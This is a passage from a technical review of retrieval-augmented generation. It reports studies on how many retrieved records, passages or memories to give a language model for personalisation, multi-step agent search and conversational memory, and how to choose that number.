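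A record in a user's history usually has an input, such as an article, and an output, such as the headline the user gave it. Pairing outputs with the wrong inputs did little harm on most tasks, as long as the outputs were the user's own. Leaving out the inputs made room in the prompt for 10% to 50% of a user's history, which raised the F1 score for film tags from .571 to .626 and ROUGE-1 for headlines from .182 to .188. Star ratings were the exception when the prompts held the same number of records, because a list of ratings is not much use without the reviews. As with passages, the best number of records therefore depends on how long each one is.

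### Longer texts

In *LongLaMP*, Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) had models write whole scientific abstracts, product reviews, Reddit posts and emails instead of headlines. The model gets a short description, such as a title and keywords, and some of the user's earlier texts. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for users who were not in the training data, with the earlier texts chosen by Contriever.

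| Reader and task | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, abstracts | .388 | .419 | .424 | .425 |
| GPT-3.5, product reviews | .277 | .288 | .293 | .298 |
| GPT-3.5, Reddit posts | .258 | .286 | .286 | .270 |
| Llama 2 7B, abstracts | .350 | .350 | .382 | .392 |
| Llama 2 7B, product reviews | .269 | .287 | .288 | .280 |
| Llama 2 7B, Reddit posts | .219 | .250 | .249 | .229 |
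| Llama 2 7B, emails | .193 | .356 | .377 | .378 |

For abstracts, GPT-3.5 gained 3.1 points from the first record, 0.5 from the second and 0.1 from the next two together. For Reddit posts, both models scored highest with one record and lower with four.

A separate test with GPT-3.5 suggests why. Without an added post, the model scored .277 on the Reddit test questions. Adding the best-matching post by the same user raised the score to .290, but a random post by that user lowered it to .269, and a random post by someone else lowered it to .256. People write about many subjects and in different tones on Reddit, so the second or third match may be little better than a random one, whereas a researcher's papers are usually more alike.

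Kumar and colleagues also trained FLAN-T5-base on these tasks. On abstracts, its ROUGE-1 fell from .368 at k = 2 to .320 at k = 4. Truncation may again be the cause, because four abstracts are a lot of text for such a small model.

### One record can be worse than none

Park's study, from October 2026, includes a test on 1,000 users, with BM25 choosing the records and GPT-3.5 as the reader.

| k | Film tag, accuracy | Star rating, mean absolute error | Headline, ROUGE-1 |
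|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .391 | .515 | .143 |
| 1 | .409 | .676 | .155 |
| 2 | .480 | .521 | .160 |
| 4 | .508 | .449 | .164 |

Compared with no past reviews, one made the rating predictions much worse, and it took four to make them clearly better. This may be because one rating is a poor guide to a person's habits. Suppose a user's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star. The average of k randomly chosen ratings then has a standard error of 1/√k, which is 1 star for one rating, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen, so each extra rating reduces the error by less than the one before. A language model doesn't calculate this average, but one unusual rating can mislead it if it relies on the ratings in its prompt.

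In smaller tests that retrieved more records, the gains levelled off at a moderate number. Beyond that, rating predictions got slightly worse, even with Park's method, which uses one trained model to choose the records and another to pick the best of eight candidate answers. With four records, this method reached an accuracy of .577 on film tags and a rating error of .354 for the same 1,000 users. On both tasks, it improved on plain retrieval by more than the gain from going from two records to four, so choosing better records and answers may help more than adding records.

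GPT-4o mini, a newer model, benefited less from the history. Its rating error was .320 with no records and .327 with four. The text of a review usually makes the rating fairly obvious, so a model that interprets the text better gains less from the user's history.

### A summary instead of records

A system can also condense the history into a short summary of the user. Richardson, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, proposed having a language model write this summary and combining it with retrieved records. Park ran the method with the summary alone.

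| History in the prompt | Rating error, GPT-3.5 | Rating error, GPT-4o mini | Paper title ROUGE-1, GPT-3.5 | Paper title ROUGE-1, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .500 | .320 | .446 | .422 |
| Four records | .440 | .327 | .457 | .466 |
| Summary only | .333 | .287 | .436 | .402 |

Both models predicted ratings better with the summary than with four records, but they wrote worse titles with the summary than with no history. A summary can state that someone rarely gives fewer than four stars, but a person's way of phrasing titles is much harder to describe than to show with a few examples. These tests had only 50 users in each of three runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

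### Learning when to stop

Each of these systems uses the same k for every request. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, first measured how this harms the output, using Qwen3.5-9B and six LaMP tasks. In the table below, quality is an index that combines the six tasks. The last column shows how often the output was worse than with no history.

| k | Quality | Tokens added | Outputs made worse |
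|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Retrieving five records gave the best results on average, but it made nearly a quarter of the outputs worse. Retrieving ten made almost a third of them worse, though it was still better on average than retrieving none.

Their alternative, called ENOUGH, builds a separate list for each request. Contriever first supplies up to 20 candidate records. A small neural network, the controller, then estimates the value of adding each candidate and the value of stopping, and picks the option with the highest estimate. It repeats this until it stops or has chosen ten records. It can also stop immediately and leave the history out. The language model writes its answer only after this selection ends.

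To train the controller, Liu, Qiu and colleagues tried many short lists on requests for which they knew the user's real output. They gave each list the score

task gain + 0.4 × user specificity − 0.1 × token cost

The task gain is how much the list raises the probability that the language model assigns to the real output. User specificity measures how much more the user's records help than closely matched records from other people. The token penalty grows with the length of the list. The researchers put all three on comparable scales before adding them. The controller learns from the best list each choice can lead to, so it can add a record that is useful only in combination with a later one.

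The lists it chose averaged 510 tokens, a little under three typical records. About one request in six got no history. Users with long histories got longer lists, averaging 727 tokens, compared with 302 for users with short histories.

The next table compares ENOUGH with two systems that always use five records. One takes Contriever's top five, and the other, PURPLE, learns which five to choose and how to order them.

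| Task and score | Top five | PURPLE's five | ENOUGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, accuracy | 64.5% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 49.8% | 52.1% | 53.9% |
| Star rating, mean absolute error | .314 | .290 | .269 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | .188 | .194 | .199 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | .461 | .453 | .482 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | .488 | .519 | .530 |
| Average tokens of history | 931 | 905 | 510 |

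ENOUGH did best on every task while using a little over half the text. Some of the improvement comes from choosing better records, since PURPLE also beat the plain top five on five of the six tasks. Stopping early also contributed, because quality fell and more outputs got worse when the controller had to use a fixed number of records.

Another test shows that the controller stops partly to save tokens. When the researchers made it add one more record after it had decided to stop, the overall score rose for 18.0% of requests. For another 28.9%, the output improved but the overall score did not, and for 16.9% the output got worse. So one more record helped the output more often than it hurt, but after three more, the output was worse for 35.9% of requests. Training the controller without the token cost lengthened the average list from 512 to 741 tokens and raised quality slightly, from 99.9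 to 100.2 on the paper's index. A developer willing to pay for more tokens could therefore use somewhat longer lists than ENOUGH does.

### Why the best number differs from question answering

In question answering, retrieving more items helps mainly by supplying missing evidence, as it did for GPT-5 on MultiHop-RAG. Personalisation doesn't depend on finding a specific set of facts in the user's history. Once a few records have shown how someone rates books, another similar record mostly repeats the same information.

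Retrievers make this repetition worse because they rank records by similarity to the request, which tends to fill the list with near-copies. When Liu, Qiu and colleagues added a near-duplicate to a set of candidates with one useful record, ENOUGH almost always left it out, and the average number of records selected rose only from 0.99 to 1.06. A system with a fixed k would have given the duplicate one of its k places.

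People are also inconsistent. The same person may write formally to a manager and casually to a friend, or give similar films different tags. In the next steps of the same test, an irrelevant record had little effect, but a record of a similar situation in which the user had acted differently raised the share of outputs made worse from 13.1% to 19.0%. Such a record is the personal equivalent of a hard negative, except that it is true and only unhelpful for this request.

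The age of a record also matters, because tastes and writing styles change. *LaMP* compared using the most recent record with using the most similar one, in the version of its tasks where the model predicts a user's later behaviour. The two methods scored within two points of each other on every task, so choosing records by recency works nearly as well as choosing them by similarity. Old records may partly explain why performance declines with longer lists, but none of these studies varied the age of the records while keeping k fixed.

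Using ROUGE as the metric can also change which k scores best. Suppose the reference is the rosé chocolate headline, which has nine words if "We've" counts as one. The flat headline "New Rosé Chocolate Exists" shares three words with it and gets a ROUGE-1 of 2 × 3 / (4 + 9) = 0.46. "Somebody Put Wine In Candy. Please Make It Stop" is much closer to the journalist's style but shares no words with the reference and gets 0. So the score will stay the same if extra records improve the style without adding words from the reference, and it can rise if they supply words from the same topic, even when the text sounds no more like the user.

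Liu, Qiu and colleagues found signs that some of the benefit doesn't depend on the records being the user's own. When they replaced the chosen records with closely matched ones from other people, 59% of the gain in the probability of the user's real output remained. If results improve as k rises, part of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model more examples of the task, whoever they come from.

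### User satisfaction

All the automatic scores in these studies measure how well a model reproduces what a person did. A headline can score badly even if the journalist would have preferred it to the published one. Someone who wants help writing better emails may not want a close imitation of their old ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't fully capture the quality of long, personalised texts.

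Human judgments give some support to the automatic results. Liu, Qiu and colleagues showed three annotators 200 headlines and 200 tweets from ENOUGH, each next to PURPLE's version, without naming the systems. The annotators preferred ENOUGH's version in 58.7% of judgments and called about 23% ties. They judged ENOUGH's version more consistent with the user's style about 61% of the time. But they had to guess the tastes of people they didn't know from those people's old texts, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

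None of these studies asked users how satisfied they were. The best k for satisfaction could be lower than the best k for ROUGE, for example if people dislike seeing details from their past in answers to unrelated requests. To find out, researchers would have to let people use the same assistant with different values of k and record which drafts they keep, edit or throw away.

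## What changes when an agent retrieves in several steps or from its own memory?

Most of the experiments so far used one search per question. An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly and that can use tools between calls, so it can search, read the results and search again. This helps with a question such as when the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was born. A single search has to find a passage about Röntgen's birth even though the question doesn't include his name. An agent can find his name first and use it in a second search, which makes the passage much easier to match.

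The results of each search usually stay in the prompt. If each search adds ten results of 100 tokens, the prompt holds 20,000 tokens of results after 20 searches. The model processes the whole prompt at every step, so over the run it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens of results. In general, if each of n searches adds L tokens, the model reads Ln(n + 1)/2 tokens of results in total. Doubling k doubles this total, while doubling the number of searches roughly quadruples it. Software can avoid some of this computation by reusing work from earlier steps.

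The k of a single search is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent reads. *R²-Searcher* (2026) describes a small agent that retrieves three documents per search and searches at most three times, for a maximum of nine documents. *CORE* (2026), a search tool for agents that research difficult questions, returns up to ten documents per query, and these agents can make dozens of queries. It also removes duplicates across searches, because similar queries tend to return the same documents.

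### Dividing a question into smaller ones

In *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic study of how to use a given amount of input. They measured the amount by effective context length, the total number of input tokens across all the calls a system makes before its final answer. This is the length of the prompt when the system makes one call, but it can exceed the model's context window when the system makes several.

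The single-call strategy, DRAG, puts m worked examples before the real question. Each example has its own question, k retrieved documents and a correct answer. The k documents for the real question come after the examples, with the best-ranked closest to the question. The prompt therefore holds k(m + 1) documents, only k of which were retrieved for the real question.

The iterative strategy, IterDRAG, uses worked examples that break a question into simpler ones. On each call, the model writes a sub-question, an answer to a sub-question or the final answer. Whenever it writes a sub-question, the program retrieves more documents and adds them to the prompt. After at most five rounds, the model must give its final answer.

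Yue and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, another set of questions that need several facts. They tried up to 1,000 documents and 256 worked examples. The table shows average accuracy over the four sets, in percent, for the best settings that fit each budget. A dash means the method could not use the extra budget or was not tested with it.

| Effective context length | Documents only | DRAG | IterDRAG |
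|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 39.2 | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| 32,000 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| 128,000 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| 1 million | – | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| 5 million | – | – | 58.2 |

Ordinary retrieval gained only 3 points from an eightfold increase in budget and levelled off at 128,000 tokens. At that budget IterDRAG was 11 points ahead of DRAG, which also has worked examples, so most of IterDRAG's advantage probably comes from dividing the question and searching again. Its lead over DRAG varied greatly between question sets. IterDRAG scored 74.6% and DRAG 53.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but on HotpotQA the scores were 52.8% and 52.2%. With 16,000 tokens IterDRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval on average, perhaps because several calls had to share a budget that was barely enough for one.

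Yue and colleagues describe the best score as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of the budget. The averages in the table fit that description loosely, since most of the rise comes between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and the last fivefold increase adds 0.4 points. The best score also can't fall as the budget grows, because any setting that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. When Yue and colleagues varied only the number of documents, performance peaked somewhere between 100 and 500, though recall kept rising.

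They also fitted a formula that predicts the score from k, m and the number of rounds, n:

log-odds of the score ≈ α log k + β log m + γ log n + c

The values of α and β depend on how much one document and one worked example help on the task. With a budget of a million tokens, settings chosen with a formula fitted to the other question sets reached 96.6% of the best score. But the formula can only rise or fall steadily with k, so it can't represent the peak that Yue and colleagues observed.

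### More results per search, or more searches?

Retrieving more items per search can reduce the number of searches an agent needs. *MemSearch-o1* (2026) describes an agent that extracts useful details from its results and adds them to a growing memory. With Qwen2.5-72B, increasing k at first reduced the number of steps the agent needed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, very large values of k lowered accuracy and made the agent search more often again. On MuSiQue, where the evidence is spread over many chunks, accuracy kept improving as k increased.

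An agent can also retrieve far more than it reads. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), the program saves the results of each search as files, and the agent looks through them with ordinary file commands. Most of the files never enter the prompt, so saving more has little direct effect on the price of a run. Saving 1,000 results per search was best, or within about a point of the best, for all three models. Saving 100 was competitive, and saving 10,000 brought no clear gain.

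More searching doesn't guarantee better recall. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. A single search with a dense retriever put 70% of those papers in its top 100. The two kinds of agent tested found almost none of the remaining 30%, and their final lists of 20 included only 57% and 48% of the inspiring papers that the single search had found. In one case, an agent's follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed papers that the single search had ranked in its top 30.

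Comparisons between models suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In *SAGE* (2026), a test of research agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly twice as many web searches as GPT-5 on short questions and was much less accurate. The two models differ in many other ways, so this does not show how searching more would affect the accuracy of a single model.

### Searches that end too soon

A long run can leave the prompt full of searches that found nothing. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, examined how this affects four models with downloadable weights: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. The models answered difficult questions by searching the live web for BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, and a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp-Plus. Each query returned ten results with a title, a URL and a short description.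 The agent could then open pages and had up to 100 turns.

One question was to find the serial number of an aircraft that matched several clues. In some runs, the model's final response was that it couldn't determine the answer. In another, the model gave a serial number after noting that it had not fully verified one of the clues.

In 45% to 58% of each model's runs on BrowseComp, the model either gave up or gave a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its reasoning. The share was 15% to 26% on BrowseComp-Plus and 14% to 22% on xbench-DeepSearch. The models had plenty of context left. Qwen3.5's runs on BrowseComp, for example, averaged 58,000 tokens, less than a quarter of its context window.

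Longer runs were less accurate, but that alone doesn't show that a long prompt reduces accuracy, because harder questions also take longer. Xia and colleagues found that these endings were common among failed runs, even on questions the same model usually got right. Among runs of similar length, these endings were generally more common when more of the steps had made no progress.

An experiment in the first version of Xia and colleagues' paper gives better evidence about the cause. When they kept only the last three turns in the prompt, these endings almost disappeared, but many more runs never finished. When they removed only the model's older reasoning, Qwen3.5's runs on BrowseComp grew to 72,000 tokens, yet the rate of such endings fell overall. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model may be more likely to stop when its prompt contains many of its own remarks about failed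 attempts. Prompting GLM-4.7 to continue barely helped, lowering its rate on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%.

### What to do with old results

Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of managing the prompt during a run. Three replace the history with a summary, one when the history reaches a set length, one after ten turns, and one when at least half of the last ten turns show no progress. Two delete old search results. One of these deletes all but the latest result once the prompt reaches a set length, and the other deletes all results from before the last three turns. A sixth method combines the three-turn rule with summaries. The last, FoldAgent, lets the main agent hand tasks to sub-agents that return only a summary. The table shows averages over the three question sets, with tool calls as a rough measure of the resources used.

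| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 16 | 51.8% | 20 |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3% | 52 | 60.4% | 47 |
| Summarise after ten turns | 60.7% | 35 | 58.2% | 50 |
| Summarise when progress stalls | 59.3% | 35 | 60.3% | 44 |
| Delete all but the latest result | 60.3% | 27 | 59.5% | 31 |
| Keep results from three turns | 60.1% | 31 | 59.9% | 35 |
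| Keep three turns and summarise | 62.9% | 33 | 60.2% | 35 |
| FoldAgent | 64.9% | 44 | 57.5% | 45 |

All seven methods improved accuracy and led to many more tool calls, so Xia and colleagues see them as ways to get a model to keep working. FoldAgent was the best method for Qwen3.5 but the worst for GLM-4.7, possibly because it relies on the main agent to delegate well. Deleting all but the latest result was the cheapest method for both models, and for GLM-4.7 its accuracy was within a point of the best.

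Shortening the prompt earlier can replace one kind of failure with another. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 64,000 tokens on BrowseComp, 20% of runs ended inconclusively and 16% produced no answer. When it summarised at 32,000 tokens, 2% ended inconclusively and 38% produced no answer. Accuracy was 45.0% at 64,000 tokens and 46.6% at 32,000, a difference small enough to be chance.

Running the same agent several times is an alternative to managing its prompt. With eight ordinary runs per question, majority voting gave Qwen3.5 an average accuracy of 64.9%. Excluding runs that gave up or expressed uncertainty raised it to 69.4%. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs end inconclusively, this approach matched or beat the best prompt-management methods for the same number of tool calls. Some of the benefit of managing the prompt may therefore come from the extra searching it allows.

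### Records of past attempts

An agent can also retrieve from its own memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), each item is a trajectory, the complete record of what an agent saw and did during an earlier task. The tasks come from two text-based simulations: ALFWorld, which has household chores such as heating an object and putting it away, and ScienceWorld, which has school science experiments. A scripted expert produced the trajectories, some of which end in failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the program retrieved trajectories once, at the start.

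| Reader and tasks | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, ALFWorld | 4.5 | 39.3 | 51.0 | 64.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, ScienceWorld | 10.4 | 26.6 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 29.9 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ScienceWorld | 2.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B 1M, ALFWorld | 5.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B 1M, ScienceWorld | 3.4 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 23.5 |

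Like the past reviews in a user profile, a trajectory shows how to do something but doesn't contain the answer. One example trajectory helps greatly, partly because it shows the model how to phrase its actions. More examples kept improving Ministral's score on ALFWorld, but on ScienceWorld its score levelled off at two examples.

Qwen2.5 7B 1M is a version of Qwen2.5 7B with further training on long inputs. It completed 17 of 149 ScienceWorld tasks with one trajectory and 35 with four, while the standard version completed 18 with one and 17 with four. This suggests that being able to use long prompts can raise the best k. Ferraz and colleagues caution that the two versions may also differ in their other training. The standard version did surprisingly well on ALFWorld without any trajectories, and they suspect it had seen similar tasks in training.

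Extra trajectories help only if they fit the task. On ALFWorld's harder kinds of task, Ministral's score rose from 33.9% with one trajectory to 62.8% with four when the memory held only trajectories from those kinds of task. When the memory held only trajectories from easier kinds, the score rose from 5.5% to 7.1%.

When Ministral retrieved four trajectories from the full memory, searching again at every step raised its score on ALFWorld's easier tasks from 63.5% to 70.6% but lowered its score on the harder ones from 65.0% to 55.7%. Each new search replaces the trajectories in the prompt, so the example the model is following can disappear halfway through a task.

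How the model was trained matters here too, as it did for Fusion-in-Decoder. Ferraz and colleagues trained Ministral on the easier ALFWorld tasks, then tested it on the harder ones with two trajectories in the prompt. It completed 67.2% of the harder tasks if its training prompts had contained no trajectories and 88.5% if they had.

### Old conversations

A chat assistant's memory consists mostly of earlier conversations. Many systems use a language model to turn these into facts, summaries or graphs before retrieval. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such systems with ordinary retrieval from the original text. Its system, RAW-RAG, cuts the conversations into chunks of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest to the question, and uses a reranker to choose 15 for the prompt. RAW-RAG scored higher than the other memory systems in six of seven comparisons.

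They also varied k on MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions about long histories, with GPT-4o mini as the reader. The score averages results on four abilities, including finding facts and resolving conflicting information.

| k | Score | Difference from k = 15 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | −11.7 | −14.1 to −9.4 |
| 5 | 47.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 to +0.4 |
| 10 | 47.6 | −0.8 | −2.2 to +0.7 |
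| 15 | 48.3 | – | – |
| 30 | 48.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 to +0.9 |
| 60 | 47.9 | −0.4 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| 120 | 33.7 | −14.6 | −16.8 to −12.3 |

Anything from 5 to 60 chunks works about equally well overall, and the intervals give no reason to prefer 15. But on questions that require understanding a long history, scores were 2.2 points higher with 60 chunks than with 15, a statistically significant gain.

The 14-point drop at 120 is harder to explain. The prompt then contains nearly all of the 128 candidates, so the reranker filters out almost none. But the score showed no clear loss at 60, and a gradual build-up of distractors would not usually lower it this much when the number of items doubles. Bao and colleagues tested no values between 60 and 120, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range.

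The amount of text around each chunk seems to matter less. On LongMemEval, another test of memory for conversations, RAW-RAG normally expands its 15 chunks to complete messages, for a total of about 11,400 tokens. Removing this expansion cut the retrieved text to 4,100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 87.5% to 89.2%. On MEME, which tests how well systems follow facts that change, a similar cut lowered the score from 39.3% to 38.2%. The researchers generated new answers for the shorter prompts and did not test the differences for significance, so both could be due to chance.

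Bao and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of questions for which the system retrieved enough evidence, and utilisation, the accuracy on those questions. These are R and g in the identity for a single search. The systems tested on MemoryAgentBench differed more in coverage, which ranged from 19% to 45%, than in utilisation, which ranged from 80% to 90%.

On MEME, selecting chunks helped the weaker reader but hurt the stronger one. GPT-4o mini scored 39.3% with RAW-RAG and 29.3% with the complete history in its prompt, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 43.2% and 63.2%, respectively. Some of these questions depend on a chain of updates, in which a change to one fact alters another. A search based on similarity to the question can easily miss the earlier links.

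### What carries over from a single search

Extra items still help mainly by supplying something the prompt lacks, and they help less once the most useful items are there. Ferraz and colleagues' mismatched trajectories and Bao and colleagues' plateau both fit this account. The importance of the reader also fits, since a model that handles long prompts better can often use more items.

In a single search, recall can't fall as k grows, but in an agent it can, because extra results can change the next query or lead the model to stop before it has found the evidence. A long prompt can therefore lower R as well as g and b. This kind of failure would not show up in accuracy measured only on runs that found all the evidence, or in a test that supplies the evidence in advance.

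Besides k, the number of results per search, developers of agents must choose how many searches to allow and how much old text to keep, and each choice affects the others. Ten results per search may be harmless over three searches but too many over fifty, unless the program removes the old ones. The best k therefore probably depends on how long the agent runs and what old text it removes. Yue and colleagues varied the number of documents and rounds, and Xia and colleagues varied how much of the history stayed in the prompt, but neither group varied all three.

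## How can the number be chosen for a system or for each query?

A developer can use the same k for every question, choose k separately for each question, or retrieve a long list and pass only the best items to the model. A fixed k is the easiest to set up, so a more elaborate method is justified only if it works better.

### Setting a fixed k

To choose a fixed k, a developer needs a few hundred questions, ideally from real users, with reference answers and, where possible, marked evidence. It helps to settle the prompt first, because in Mazuryk and colleagues' replication, a few changes to the instructions removed the apparent benefit of random passages. The developer then runs the same questions at several values of k, such as 0, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Zero is worth including because GPT-4o-mini wrote better code without search results than with them.

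One overall score would hide too much, so the sweep should record these separately:

- Recall, counting a question as covered only if all its evidence is in the prompt.
- Answer quality, by whatever score suits the task.
- Refusals, split by whether the prompt contained the evidence.
- Tokens read and written.
- Delay, both for a typical question and for the slowest few percent.

If recall keeps rising as k grows but answers stop improving, distractors may be the problem, and filtering is worth trying. If recall levels off early at a low value, a larger k won't help much, and the search step needs to be improved. If refusals fall while wrong answers rise, the longer list may just be giving the model more material for guesses.

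Small differences between settings are easy to over-read. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at k = 5 and 72 at k = 10:

| | Right at k = 10 | Wrong at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at k = 5 | 65 | 5 |
| Wrong at k = 5 | 7 | 23 |

McNemar's test counts only the 12 questions whose result changed. If the settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur 77% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse to 9 points better. No two-point difference on 100 questions can be significant in this test. Even if k = 10 had corrected two answers and spoiled none, both changes would go the same way by chance half the time. With the same proportions, the difference would still fall just short of significance on 1,000 questions (p ≈ .08) but would be significant on 2,000 (p ≈ .01).

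Sweeps rarely produce a clear winner, so it makes sense to decide in advance how to break near-ties. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) compare ways of filtering documents and, among those within a point of the best, keep the one with the fewest model calls. The equivalent for a sweep is to take the smallest k within a point of the best, then check it on questions not used to choose it.

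The price of a larger k is easy to calculate. With 200-token passages and 300 tokens of instructions and question, raising k from 5 to 50 lengthens the prompt from 1,300 tokens to 10,300. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the extra 9,000 tokens cost 0.9 cents per question, or $9,000 per million questions. If accuracy rises by two percentage points, that $9,000 yields 20,000 more correct answers, at 45 cents each. That might be worthwhile in a law firm's system but probably not in a free trivia app.

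### Cutting the list at the largest gap

Some questions need one passage and others need dozens, so any fixed k is a compromise. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, choose k for each question from the retriever's scores alone, with no training and no extra call to a language model. Their method, Adaptive-k, has four steps:

1. Score every passage against the question and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
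2. Calculate the drop from each score to the next.
3. Find the largest drop within the top 90% of the list, and keep every passage above it.
4. Add the next five passages as a safety margin.

Here is an invented list of ten scores:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | .82 | .80 | .77 | .61 | .60 | .58 | .57 | .55 | .54 | .37 |
| Drop to the next | .02 | .03 | .16 | .01 | .02 | .01 | .02 | .01 | .17 | – |

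The largest drop comes after rank 9, but Adaptive-k ignores it because the next passage is outside the top 90% of the list. The second-largest drop comes after rank 3, so Adaptive-k keeps the first three passages and adds five more, giving the reader eight.

Taguchi and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with about 110,000 tokens of text to choose from for each question. The table shows average accuracy in percent. A fixed budget means filling the prompt with the highest-scoring passages up to a set number of tokens.

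| Reader | No passages | Fixed 1,000 tokens | Adaptive-k | Fixed 5,000 tokens | All the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.3 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 79.3 |

Taguchi and colleagues stress that Adaptive-k used 99% fewer tokens than the full text, but a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens saved as much and scored about the same. Adaptive-k's prompts averaged about 930 tokens and the passages had up to about 100 tokens each, so the reader model received roughly nine passages, five of which came from the safety margin. The 5,000-token budget scored 2 to 9 points higher with all five reader models but used about four times as many tokens.

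Adaptive-k helps more when the amount of relevant text varies widely. HoloBench contains questions such as which colleges in California have more than 10,000 students, and its designers can control how much of a 100,000-token text is relevant. As the relevant part grew from 5,000 tokens to 50,000, Adaptive-k retrieved between 66% and 76% of it, while the share retrieved with a fixed 5,000-token budget fell from 52% to 8%. With GPT-4o, Adaptive-k averaged 37.3%, well ahead of the 29.8% for Self-Route, which supplies the full text only if the model judges 5,000 tokens insufficient. GPT-4o tended to judge them sufficient too readily. But a fixed budget of 25,000 tokens scored 38.6% and used about a quarter fewer tokens than Adaptive-k.

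Taguchi and colleagues argue that nobody knows the best fixed budget in advance. That is true for a developer with no labelled questions, and Adaptive-k is a reasonable choice in that case. A developer who can test a range of budgets on labelled questions needs it less.

Adaptive-k fails when the scores are poor. On HotpotQA, it found 70.8% of the relevant passages with an embedding model called BGE, but 5.5% with another called GTE. GTE ranked these passages badly wherever the list was cut. A bad ranking can't be detected from the scores alone, and it can have a large gap too. On HoloBench, GTE did better than BGE. Someone could also plant a passage with an artificially high score to create a gap and keep real evidence out of the prompt.

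*ViSAR*, a method for page images by Mialland, Plantevit and colleagues (2026), uses the pages' scores and also compares the pages with each other, giving more weight to content related to the question. It then chooses how many pages to use, up to a maximum that the developer sets. This cut the total time to answer by up to 58.9%, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A vision model takes a long time to process page images, so dropping a few of them saves much more time than dropping a few short passages.

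### Predicting k from the question

Another approach is to estimate k before searching. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether a question needs two, three or four facts. The system then retrieves that many passages. The classifier was right 87% of the time overall and about 77% on MuSiQue. The table shows exact match in percent with their best retriever and Flan-T5-XL, an older model, as the reader.

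| Method | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five passages | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Predicted number | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| Five passages, then a language model picks the predicted number | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

On two of the three sets, using the predicted number alone did no better than always using five passages. The classifier's mistakes weren't the main reason, because in a test on MuSiQue with a simpler retriever, setting the number of passages to the true number of facts scored 12.8%, below the 14.1% for five passages. Two passages are enough for a question that needs two facts only if the retriever ranks the right ones first and second, so retrieving two misses a fact whose passage is ranked fourth.

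When Iratni and colleagues simulated a perfect retriever, the system scored 52.3% with the best fixed k, 53.5% with k chosen by the classifier and 56.4% with k set to the number of facts each question needed. Knowing that number therefore added only about four points over the best fixed k, even with perfect retrieval.

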